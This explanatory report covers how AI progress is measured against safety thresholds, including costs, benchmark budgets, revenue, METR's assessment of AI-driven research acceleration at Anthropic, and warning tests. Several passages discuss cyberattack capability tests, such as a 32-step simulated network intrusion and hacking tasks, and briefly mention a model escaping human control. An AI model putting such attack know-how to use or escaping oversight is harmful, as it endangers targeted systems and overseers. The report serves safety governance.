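Here $C$ is the training compute, $F$ is a chip's top speed in FLOP per second, $u$ is the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and $p$ is the price of renting the chip for an hour (3,600 seconds). For Nvidia's H800 chip, $F$ is $9.89 \times 10^{14}$. Denain and Wu assume that $u$ is roughly 15–35% in pretraining and that $p$ is $1.50 to $3.00. Repeating Llama 3.1's training run on H800s would then cost from $46 million to $213 million for the same operations.

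The total also depends on which expenses are counted. A 2024 study by Epoch AI attributed 47–67% of development costs to hardware, 29–49% to research staff and 2–6% to energy. Including failed experiments and unreleased models changes the total even more. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went on the final training runs of released models. OpenAI could therefore have accurately reported two figures about ten times apart, depending on whether it counted all of this computing or only the final runs. The share spent on final runs was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers.

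Even the trend in training costs is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that they are rising 3.5-fold a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's database, finds that the most expensive run as of July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. If costs had grown 3.5-fold a year since GPT-4, it would have cost about 65 times as much. Some of the gap may come from missing data, since many leading models have no published compute estimate.

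A threshold set in dollars would also go out of date faster than one set in operations. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, the cost of training a model with that ability falls about ninefold. A model that costs $100 million to train today could then be matched for about $11 million in a year and little more than $1 million in two.

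Training cost is a better guide to who can afford to build a leading model. It can still mislead, because a company that learns from the leaders which methods work can skip many experiments. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in the spending of the two Chinese companies. MiniMax spent a larger share on final training runs than OpenAI did, as one would expect of a company catching up, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's.

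### What the same performance costs to buy

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how quickly the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token available at the time. They then estimated how the price of a given score changed between April 2024 and November 2025, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

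| Benchmark | Yearly fall in the price of a given score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The last row rests on only 13 data points, and its interval is wide enough to include no fall at all.

Epoch AI earlier estimated that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It used the price per token, which overstates the saving when newer models use more tokens per answer. If the price per token falls to a tenth but a model uses five times as many tokens, the answer costs half as much.

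Part of the fall in price comes from competition. Any company can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price near the cost of running it. Among such models, the price of reaching a given score on GPQA-Diamond fell by a factor of 4.6 a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4, which leaves a factor of about 3.2 for better methods.

The cost of running the best available model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the newest models were larger and reasoned for longer. Users who always buy the best model therefore pay more each year, even though the price of last year's performance falls sharply.

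Falling prices matter for misuse even if the best models stop improving. A government or a large criminal group could pay $10,000 each time it used a dangerous ability, but almost anyone could pay $10. A thousandfold fall in price takes about 4.3 years at 5-fold a year and three years at 10-fold. The price of achieving the highest scores on GPQA-Diamond fell much faster, at 31-fold a year, and at that rate a thousandfold fall would take two years. An indicator that tracks only the best model's ability would miss these price changes.

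A developer could instead track the cost of one success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of succeeding. If an attempt at a cyberattack costs $50 and works 5% of the time, a success costs $1,000 on average. If the price of an attempt then falls to $10, a success costs $200, even if the model has not improved. The developer could set a threshold at the amount it thinks a typical attacker could spend.

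This indicator can't warn of a new ability, because an ability has no price until some model has it. Even then, the developer's safeguards can keep the ability off the market, although the developer can't enforce them on a model whose weights anyone can download.

### When the score depends on the budget

A benchmark score is usually measured at a single budget, such as a maximum number of tokens per question. In a July 2026 note on measures of ability, METR treats the score as a function of the resources used, $s(x)$, where $x$ can be money, tokens or time. One score at a reasonable budget is enough if the curve soon flattens, but if the curve keeps rising, a score means little unless the budget is also given.

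Both kinds of curve occur in practice. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models far more tokens than testers normally do and let them submit answers repeatedly. This table covers the five benchmarks on which they tested the same six models.

| Benchmark | Usual maximum budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain (percentage points) |
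|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two most responsive benchmarks varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. In a separate set of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. The tests therefore did not establish the models' maximum ability at hacking, a field where companies have set capability thresholds. Newer models also solved harder tasks with large budgets, so a test with a fixed small budget could miss more of their ability with each generation.

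Curves for different models can cross. In this invented example, two models and a person work on the same problem, and a program scores the result out of 100.

| Spending | Model A | Model B | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 25 | 5 | 1 |
| $1,000 | 35 | 30 | 10 |
| $2,000 | 38 | 50 | 20 |
| $4,000 | 40 | 65 | 40 |
| $8,000 | 41 | 80 | 80 |

Model A is better at $100 and $1,000, and model B is better from $2,000 upwards. A tester who reported only the scores at $1,000 would rank them in the opposite order from one who reported only the scores at $2,000.

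METR's "expenditure horizon" is the largest budget at which an AI does at least as well as a person given the same money. Model A's expenditure horizon is $4,000 and model B's is $8,000, so model B ranks higher by this measure.

The same table shows how much an employer could save by using a model instead of a person. Model A reaches a score of 35 for $1,000, and a person would need $3,500 to match it, so the employer saves $2,500. Model B reaches 50 for $2,000, and a person would need $5,000, so the employer saves $3,000. Those are the largest savings in the table, and model B is ahead here too, though by less. An attacker with no skill and $100 to spend would still choose model A, so a misuse threshold needs a stated budget regardless of how the models compare with people.

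### What a task costs when AI does it

An inexpensive AI attempt can still lead to an expensive result if somebody has to check it and repair the failures. METR's note describes a calculation from GDPval, a test based on professional work, that adds the costs of the attempt, an expert's review, and human work when the attempt fails. Suppose a person charges $400 for a job, an AI attempt costs $5 and a review costs $60. If half the attempts succeed, the average cost is $5 + $60 + $200, or $265. If only a tenth succeed, it is $425, which is more than hiring the person from the start.

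METR (2026) estimated expenditure horizons for AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Answers from two prolific contributors implied that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. METR then let AI agents work on the problem, with budgets that also covered their experiments.

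After more than $10,000 of spending, the agents had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,000. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but these were small compared with everything people had spent on the problem. The human side of the comparison is rough because it depends largely on two interviews. The agents also worked alone, and a person working with an agent might do much better than either.

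The threshold to watch for here is the point at which AI outperforms people at every budget, so the curves no longer cross. METR notes that if this happened throughout AI research, it would meet many definitions of automated AI research, including those in several companies' safety policies. The expenditure horizon would then have no finite value, but testers could still report the ratio of human cost to AI cost for the same result.

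### Lewis's case for money

Gregory Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress because they measure consequences people care about. The price a customer will pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to that customer, though not how much more capable the model is. A doubling of unemployment plainly matters, while people can reasonably ask why they should care about an ECI of 300 or a time horizon of a year. Most accounts of AI transforming the world involve drastic economic change along the way, so if economic statistics don't show that change, the transformation may not have happened yet.

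Lewis gives the example of programming, where AI agents have changed the way many people work while METR's time horizons continued along their existing trend. Revenue growth, however, sped up. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first three months of 2026. One explanation it offers is that coding agents became good enough to be widely useful around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. If so, revenue reflected a threshold in usefulness that was not visible in the capability charts.

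Economic figures are hard to interpret, and Lewis does not claim otherwise. AI companies' revenue has grown roughly exponentially, while any effect on employment remains hard to see. Investors may also be subsidising demand, in which case customers would buy less if they had to pay the full cost.

### Anthropic's revenue as a test

Anthropic published its results for the third quarter of 2026 in November, as it prepared to list its shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) reports revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The first-quarter figure below comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, and the second-quarter figure from Lipschultz and Metz's *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (2026).

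| Quarter | Revenue | Growth over the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | – |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.8 billion | – |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Just over $11.5 billion | About 140% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | About 47% |

Revenue growth slowed sharply, although 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue by more than four in a year. Anthropic's models kept improving despite the slowdown. A week after publishing these results, the company released Claude Fable 5.2, whose ECI was 11.5 points higher than that of Claude Fable 5, released in June. That gain equals nearly ten months of progress at the usual rate.

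Revenue growth can slow for reasons unrelated to models' abilities. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported in June that some business customers were objecting to their bills and considering cheaper open models. A chip shortage can also limit sales. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while supply was growing only three- to fourfold.

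Price changes also make revenue harder to interpret. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from charging customers for the tokens they use, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). If a price war cut the price of a token by 80% and customers used five times as many tokens, revenue would stay the same while AI did five times as much work.

A company's sales can also rise because it takes customers from a rival. Adding OpenAI's revenue to Anthropic's cancels out the effect of customers moving between the two. You and Bye put the combined annual rate at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. But when a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue and OpenAI counts only its own share, so the sum mixes two definitions. Profit is even harder to interpret. Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion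 for the first nine months of 2026 included a $94 billion accounting adjustment, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

Revenue also lags ability, because customers need time to find uses for a model and reorganise their work around it. GPT-3 came out in 2020, but OpenAI reportedly earned only $28 million in 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then raised its revenue to an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023, through some mixture of better models and a product that more people could use. You and Bye expect revenue to keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving. A developer earns nothing from a stronger model that it uses only internally, so sales might not reflect the most important advance until long after it happened.

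Revenue is a leading indicator in one respect, because it helps pay for the computing power behind later models. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Associated Press reports commitments to spend another $895.4 billion, with $70 billion due within 12 months. These figures indicate how much computing power a company expects to have, but not what it will achieve with it.

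The most natural revenue threshold is an economic one, such as a government deciding to prepare for large changes in employment once AI companies' sales reach a certain share of national income. You and Bye calculate that if revenue tripled every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but it implies that within that time either growth will slow or AI will reshape the economy. California already has a revenue test, but uses it to measure a company's size rather than its models' abilities.

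Revenue gives almost no warning of the dangers behind most capability thresholds. Very few customers want to make a pathogen, so a model that learned to help them would add almost nothing to quarterly revenue of $17 billion. Good safeguards would block even those sales, and an attacker running a downloaded model would pay its developer nothing. A model's ability to escape human control would also bring in no revenue, because nobody would buy it.

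## How much AI speeds up AI research

Revenue is a poor measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Several companies have a capability threshold for this speedup, usually called "automated AI R&D" (research and development). Unlike their other thresholds, crossing this one would change how fast models approach all the rest. If progress doubled in speed, an ability forecast from the old trend to be a year away would arrive in six months, leaving developers half as long to prepare safeguards.

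In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) add that defences against misuse might fall behind and new models might become harder to understand. AI could also speed up safety research, which is one reason OpenAI wants to automate research, but the company says it cannot assume that safety work will keep pace.

AI progress could speed up dramatically before AI replaces researchers, for example if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the direction. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the risk from automated research was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed that the risk was very low but found this argument inadequate.

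### What the companies have promised

Anterola and colleagues compare the wording of three companies' thresholds:

| Company | Required speed of progress | Compared with | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (April 2026) | Twice as fast, observed or expected | Progress without significant help from AI | Two years' progress in one year |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Five times as fast | Equivalent progress in 2024 | "Several months" |
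| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | "Substantially accelerating" | Historical rates | Not stated |

All three also require AI to be a cause of the acceleration. Anthropic's wording is the loosest on this point, since it requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

A company that moves at five times its old speed for three months gains as much extra progress as one that moves at twice its old speed for a year. The first makes 15 months of progress in three months and the second makes 24 months of progress in 12, so each gains 12 months. Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold that all companies would share as a minimum: progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months. They chose the higher speed because a model would have to be more advanced to cause it, so every company should be able to accept this minimum and keep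 a stricter threshold of its own.

This common threshold could miss a slower acceleration that lasted much longer. A company that worked at twice its usual speed for three years would gain three extra years of progress without crossing the threshold.

### Choosing a measure, a baseline and a period

"Five times faster" has no value until somebody chooses what to measure, which past rate to compare it with, and how long the change must last. Anterola and colleagues suggest the Epoch Capabilities Index as the measure. They calculate a company's rate of progress from two of its record-setting models:

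$$r = \frac{C_n - C_{n-k}}{t_n - t_{n-k}}$$

Here $C_n$ is the latest model's score and $t_n$ is its release date, while $C_{n-k}$ and $t_{n-k}$ are the score and release date of the model $k$ record-setters earlier. The company crosses the threshold if $r$ is at least five times the baseline rate, $r_0$, and the two releases are at least three months apart.

They tried this on Claude Mythos Preview, using scores from Anthropic's index, the AECI. The baseline was the gain from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 16 points in 357 days, or 16.4 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier. That is 43.6 points a year, or 2.66 times the baseline, so the model did not cross the threshold. Compared with Claude Opus 4.6, released 61 days before Mythos Preview, the ratio would have been 3.29. The three-month rule excludes that comparison,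 which limits the influence of a single jump like the one that complicated Anthropic's choice of breakpoint.

The baseline can matter more than the period. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its public index rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 afterwards. A company now gaining 30 points a year would be progressing at 3.6 times the first rate but only 1.9 times the second. Anterola and colleagues would accept a baseline from 2018–2024 or from 2024 alone, as long as it stays fixed. If the company's progress became 50% faster every year, the ratio to a fixed baseline would pass 5 in the fourth year, while the ratio to the previous year would stay at 1.5.

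They also argue, correctly, that an index can miss some abilities and still show a change of pace. But a ratio of two speeds is meaningful only if the steps on the scale are equal, and Gregory Lewis doubts that the index's are. A company could also delay a release to lower its apparent rate of progress, so Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date when a model became available internally.

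### How much of the work AI does

Companies can observe their own research much sooner than they can measure a change in the pace of progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October its agents completed without human help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference.

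These success rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so they depend on that choice as well as on the agents. If researchers learned which tasks suit an agent and did the rest themselves, the rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same. If they gave better agents harder work, the rate could stay flat while the agents improved. OpenAI reduces this problem by grouping tasks by how long a person would need, but it has to estimate that time.

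An earlier report with the same title, published by OpenAI in September, gives more detail about how researchers use agents. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and the results exclude cases where it was uncertain. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

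By mid-August, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Before June, their total running time was less than the total time people worked. The median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Running time and spending measure inputs to research, so an agent that runs all night on a failed experiment increases both.

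Requests for technical help may be better evidence that agents do useful work. According to the September report, researchers posted fewer of them in one of OpenAI's main internal support channels, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Agents therefore seem to have relieved a bottleneck, although nobody knows how much this sped up research.

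### How much faster people work

The simplest way to estimate researchers' speed-up is to ask them. In a LessWrong thread by wunan, power users of Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median speed-up of 2 times and a mean above 3. One commenter there rejected these figures because METR had found that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that by November 2026, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a speed-up of about 12 times with internal models.

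METR has the same concern about Anthropic's surveys. To assess Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest probability they could choose was "<50%", so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 49% would have given the same answer. Employees could also see from the survey's title that Anthropic was using it to judge a safety threshold. Five employees at first chose a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them individually to clarify. METR worried that such conversations could push people towards answers that imply less risk, although it had no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure.

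Even an accurate figure for one kind of work can greatly overstate the effect on a whole project. If AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI makes 80 hours of that work ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster.

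| Share of the work that becomes ten times faster | Overall speed-up | Share of the remaining time spent on unchanged work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 91% |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 71% |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 53% |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 9% |

If AI instantly did 80 hours of a 100-hour project, the project would still be only five times faster. OpenAI expects its own research to follow this pattern, with the tasks hardest to automate taking up more of researchers' effort and becoming the main bottlenecks. This calculation assumes that a project always needs the same mix of work. Researchers may get a larger speedup by choosing projects with more of the work that AI accelerates.

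Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original time-horizon study, uses similar reasoning to infer researchers' speed-up from the amount of code they write. If programming used to take half their time and every project needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant programming could only double the code they produced. A larger increase would suggest that AI had sped up the other work too. But researchers may also write more code for each useful result. One commenter says that easier coding lets them test more product ideas, but that they don't find good ones any more often. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the model's assumptions.

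### From faster researchers to faster progress

Researchers must become much more than twice as fast to double the pace of AI progress, because progress also comes from growth in training compute. In an example from Anthropic's policy, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, which together have the effect of a ninefold increase in compute. Doubling that pace means fitting two years of progress into one, an 81-fold increase. If compute still only triples, efficiency has to rise 27-fold, which would normally take three years.

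Cotra applies this reasoning to Anthropic and estimates that progress in efficiency would have to be about 2 to 3 times as fast, allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up is due to AI. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experimental compute matter equally:

$$\text{rate of progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experimental compute}}$$

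If experimental compute stays the same, doubling the rate of research takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed to keep up the new pace keeps growing. Cotra's final estimate is about ten times as much labour. This is like each researcher doing ten days of work every day, which is worth more than a team of ten because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

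The estimate is close to the 12-fold figure that Anthropic's staff report, but both numbers are weakly supported. The model gives labour an exponent of one-half. With an exponent of one-third, tripling the rate would take 27 times as much labour, and with two-thirds, about five times as much. Cotra acknowledges that a figure substantially above or below ten is plausible.

The bottleneck example also gives reason to doubt a tenfold speed-up. Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, a project could become ten times faster only if the remaining work had originally taken no more than a tenth of the time. OpenAI's agents fail at more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks when working alone. Agents can still help a lot on tasks they can't finish alone, and Anthropic's internal models may be better, but the two accounts of research inside leading companies are hard to reconcile.

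### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had a chance to look directly for an overall speed-up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens.

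METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate depends on which models and methods the analysis includes:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
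| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It gives two possible reasons the result is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent unreleased internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. These models also make it much less plausible that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old pace, which someone could still argue from the public models alone.

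Anthropic's threshold also depends on what caused the speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If that share applies to the main estimate, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which alone would raise the pace to roughly 1.7 times the earlier trend.

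Readers cannot check this attribution because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could disclose the existence of the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Publishing everything might not have settled the question, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

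The result still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's assessment, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

### Meeting a threshold by expectation

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), however, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a speed-up above 2 plausible, although Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97.

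METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public version of Anthropic's report could reasonably have thought the threshold was much further away.

In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended its filing to say that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

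Anthropic could make this determination without first proving that progress had doubled, because its threshold applies to expected as well as observed acceleration. Proving it would have taken time. At the AECI's earlier rate of about 15.5 points a year, doubling the pace adds only about four points in three months, while the uncertainty around a single leading model's score on the public index can span more than six points. After a year, the extra gain would be 15.5 points, which is much easier to distinguish from noise, but by then the company would have made two years of progress at the earlier rate.

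A fivefold acceleration would be far easier to confirm, since it would add about 15.5 points in three months. But by the time anyone confirmed it, it would have produced a full year of extra progress. At METR's estimate of 1.9, Anthropic would be well below the common threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose. They acknowledge that their test measures only past progress. A new model's score reflects research done before that model existed, and by the time testers have measured it, the model may already be speeding up work on its successor.

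Acting on expectations avoids much of this delay, but it leaves more to the company's judgement. Outsiders can check a forecast only if the company wrote it down beforehand, with a measure and a date. A company that expected no acceleration could also be wrong for months before its models' scores revealed the mistake.

### How companies divide their compute

METR's review of the February risk report recommended tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI research, because these could give earlier warning than surveys. Larsen and Dean's proposal to limit the share of compute used to make AI more capable would require companies to report how they divide their compute among uses. If a company doubled the share it used for experiments to improve future models and cut the share serving customers, the report would show the change at once, while the company's total compute and its latest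 model's scores could stay the same for months.

A report on a single model or training run could miss this. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after finding preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. The compute allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% the following week, but most of the freed compute apparently went to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the reduction. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the combined allocation, which fell by only about 2%.

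Compute is harder to divide by purpose than by model. Most of the Astra-class compute that OpenAI recorded between 20 July and 6 August was for testing safety and security improvements, but the work was still reinforcement learning on a very capable model. An experiment that makes a model easier to supervise may also make it more useful. A company facing a limit on capability research would have a reason to classify such work as safety research, so outside auditors would need to examine a sample of experiments as well as the totals.

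### What outsiders can check

How much outsiders would gain from Anthropic's September 2026 proposal to publish measures of its own pace depends on the measure, since some of the evidence exists only inside a company:

| Evidence | What outsiders can check alone | What they would need from the company |
|---|---|---|
| Models' test scores | Scores of released models | Scores and completion dates of internal models |
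| Share of research tasks AI completes | Almost nothing | Records of the tasks and the rules for judging success |
| Speed-up of researchers | Almost nothing | Controlled trials, or records of work before and after |
| Division of compute | Rough estimates of the total | Usage records and a sample of the experiments |
| Expected acceleration | Nothing until later models appear | Dated forecasts, recorded in advance |

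The row on test scores looks the most reassuring, but Kinniment and colleagues found that even public models' abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. Companies also do their research with unreleased models.

METR's terms of access have improved. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review of the February risk report. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so. An evaluator with these rights can tell the public that a company's account is misleading, as METR did over the August report. This is a real check, although the public has to trust METR's judgement of evidence the public cannot see. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to obtain the full assessment, by subpoena if necessary.

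OpenAI supports a law requiring companies to publicly track how close AI is to improving itself. The law would need to set common definitions for the companies' figures to be comparable. Epoch AI and Anthropic already have separate versions of the capabilities index, and OpenAI's November report includes a third version.

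## Turning a measure into a warning before a threshold

A company that tracks any of these measures still has to decide which reading should make it act. That reading has to come early enough to leave time to build safeguards against the dangerous ability, which can take months. To set up a warning, the company names the ability, chooses a test for it, sets an alarm level below the threshold, decides how often to measure, and decides in advance what it will do if a result reaches the alarm level.

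### Naming a dangerous ability

Most large developers have taken the first step in their safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* gives an example of a threshold, which a model reaches if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

For cyberattacks, OpenAI's framework has two levels, which Anterola and colleagues reprint. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. One way to reach "Critical" is to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

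Other companies draw the line elsewhere. Google DeepMind's cyberattack threshold depends on how much extra harm a model would cause, so a model could reach OpenAI's "High" level without reaching DeepMind's. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cyberattack threshold at all. To compare such thresholds, Anterola and colleagues convert them into expected harm:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{attempts a year} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{harm per success}$$

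Suppose criminals attempt a type of attack 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, the expected harm rises to $300 million, so the model adds $200 million. The real inputs are much less certain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They found too little evidence to propose a number for biology.

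*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes criteria for choosing "tripwires", the abilities that should trigger costly safeguards. The ability should create a plausible threat with a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but real chance of causing more than $100 billion. The safeguards should also be hard to build, because if a quick, cheap measure would remove the risk, a company can adopt it immediately without waiting for a tripwire.

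Karnofsky suggests six tripwires: two for chemical and biological weapons, two for cyberattacks, one for persuasion and one for automated AI research. A model crosses the more basic weapons tripwire if it can advise a college-educated person with no relevant expertise as well as a human expert could, so that the person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This is more precise than "significantly help", because testers can compare the model with a human adviser. A model crosses one of the cyberattack tripwires if it can raise a moderately funded state programme to the technical level of the top intelligence services. Karnofsky thinks the argument that crossing a tripwire could lead to very high damage is probably weaker for cyberattacks than for some of the other tripwires.

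### Choosing a test and an alarm level

For each tripwire, Karnofsky describes a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that somebody could in principle run within about a year. For biology, the model would guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. For cyberattacks, people with the skills of a mid-level state programme would use the model to attack organisations that had agreed to it. A model could pass and still lack the dangerous ability, since a controlled test differs from the real world. But no practical test could then rule out the ability, so Karnofsky argues the company should act as if the model might have it.

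Limit evals are slow and expensive, so companies usually start with a cheaper test. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer may first compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model already judged safe. If the new model is stronger, the developer can test a "bottleneck", a skill that experts think attackers lack, such as hands-on laboratory work. The most demanding method simulates much of the threat. Novices attempt a sequence of harmless tasks with or without the model, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. For cyberattacks, researchers have built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into. Anterola and colleagues use it as a proxy for real ability.

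Developers can use the tests that are easier to run to set the alarm level. Karnofsky recommends tests that a model would have to pass before it could pass the limit eval. A model that fails one of them probably lacks the dangerous ability, but passing doesn't show that a model has it. If the threshold were completing all 32 steps of the network attack without help, a developer could set the alarm at 20 steps. The right number depends on how quickly the number of steps models can complete is rising and how long the developer needs to prepare.

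Testing has to keep up with changes in the model, including those made after pretraining. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months, in addition to those triggered by rises in effective compute, because fine-tuning and better tools can add ability without a new training run. To catch early signs during training, the Frontier Model Forum suggests measuring perplexity on scientific text, which can reveal growing knowledge of a subject before ordinary benchmarks are usable.

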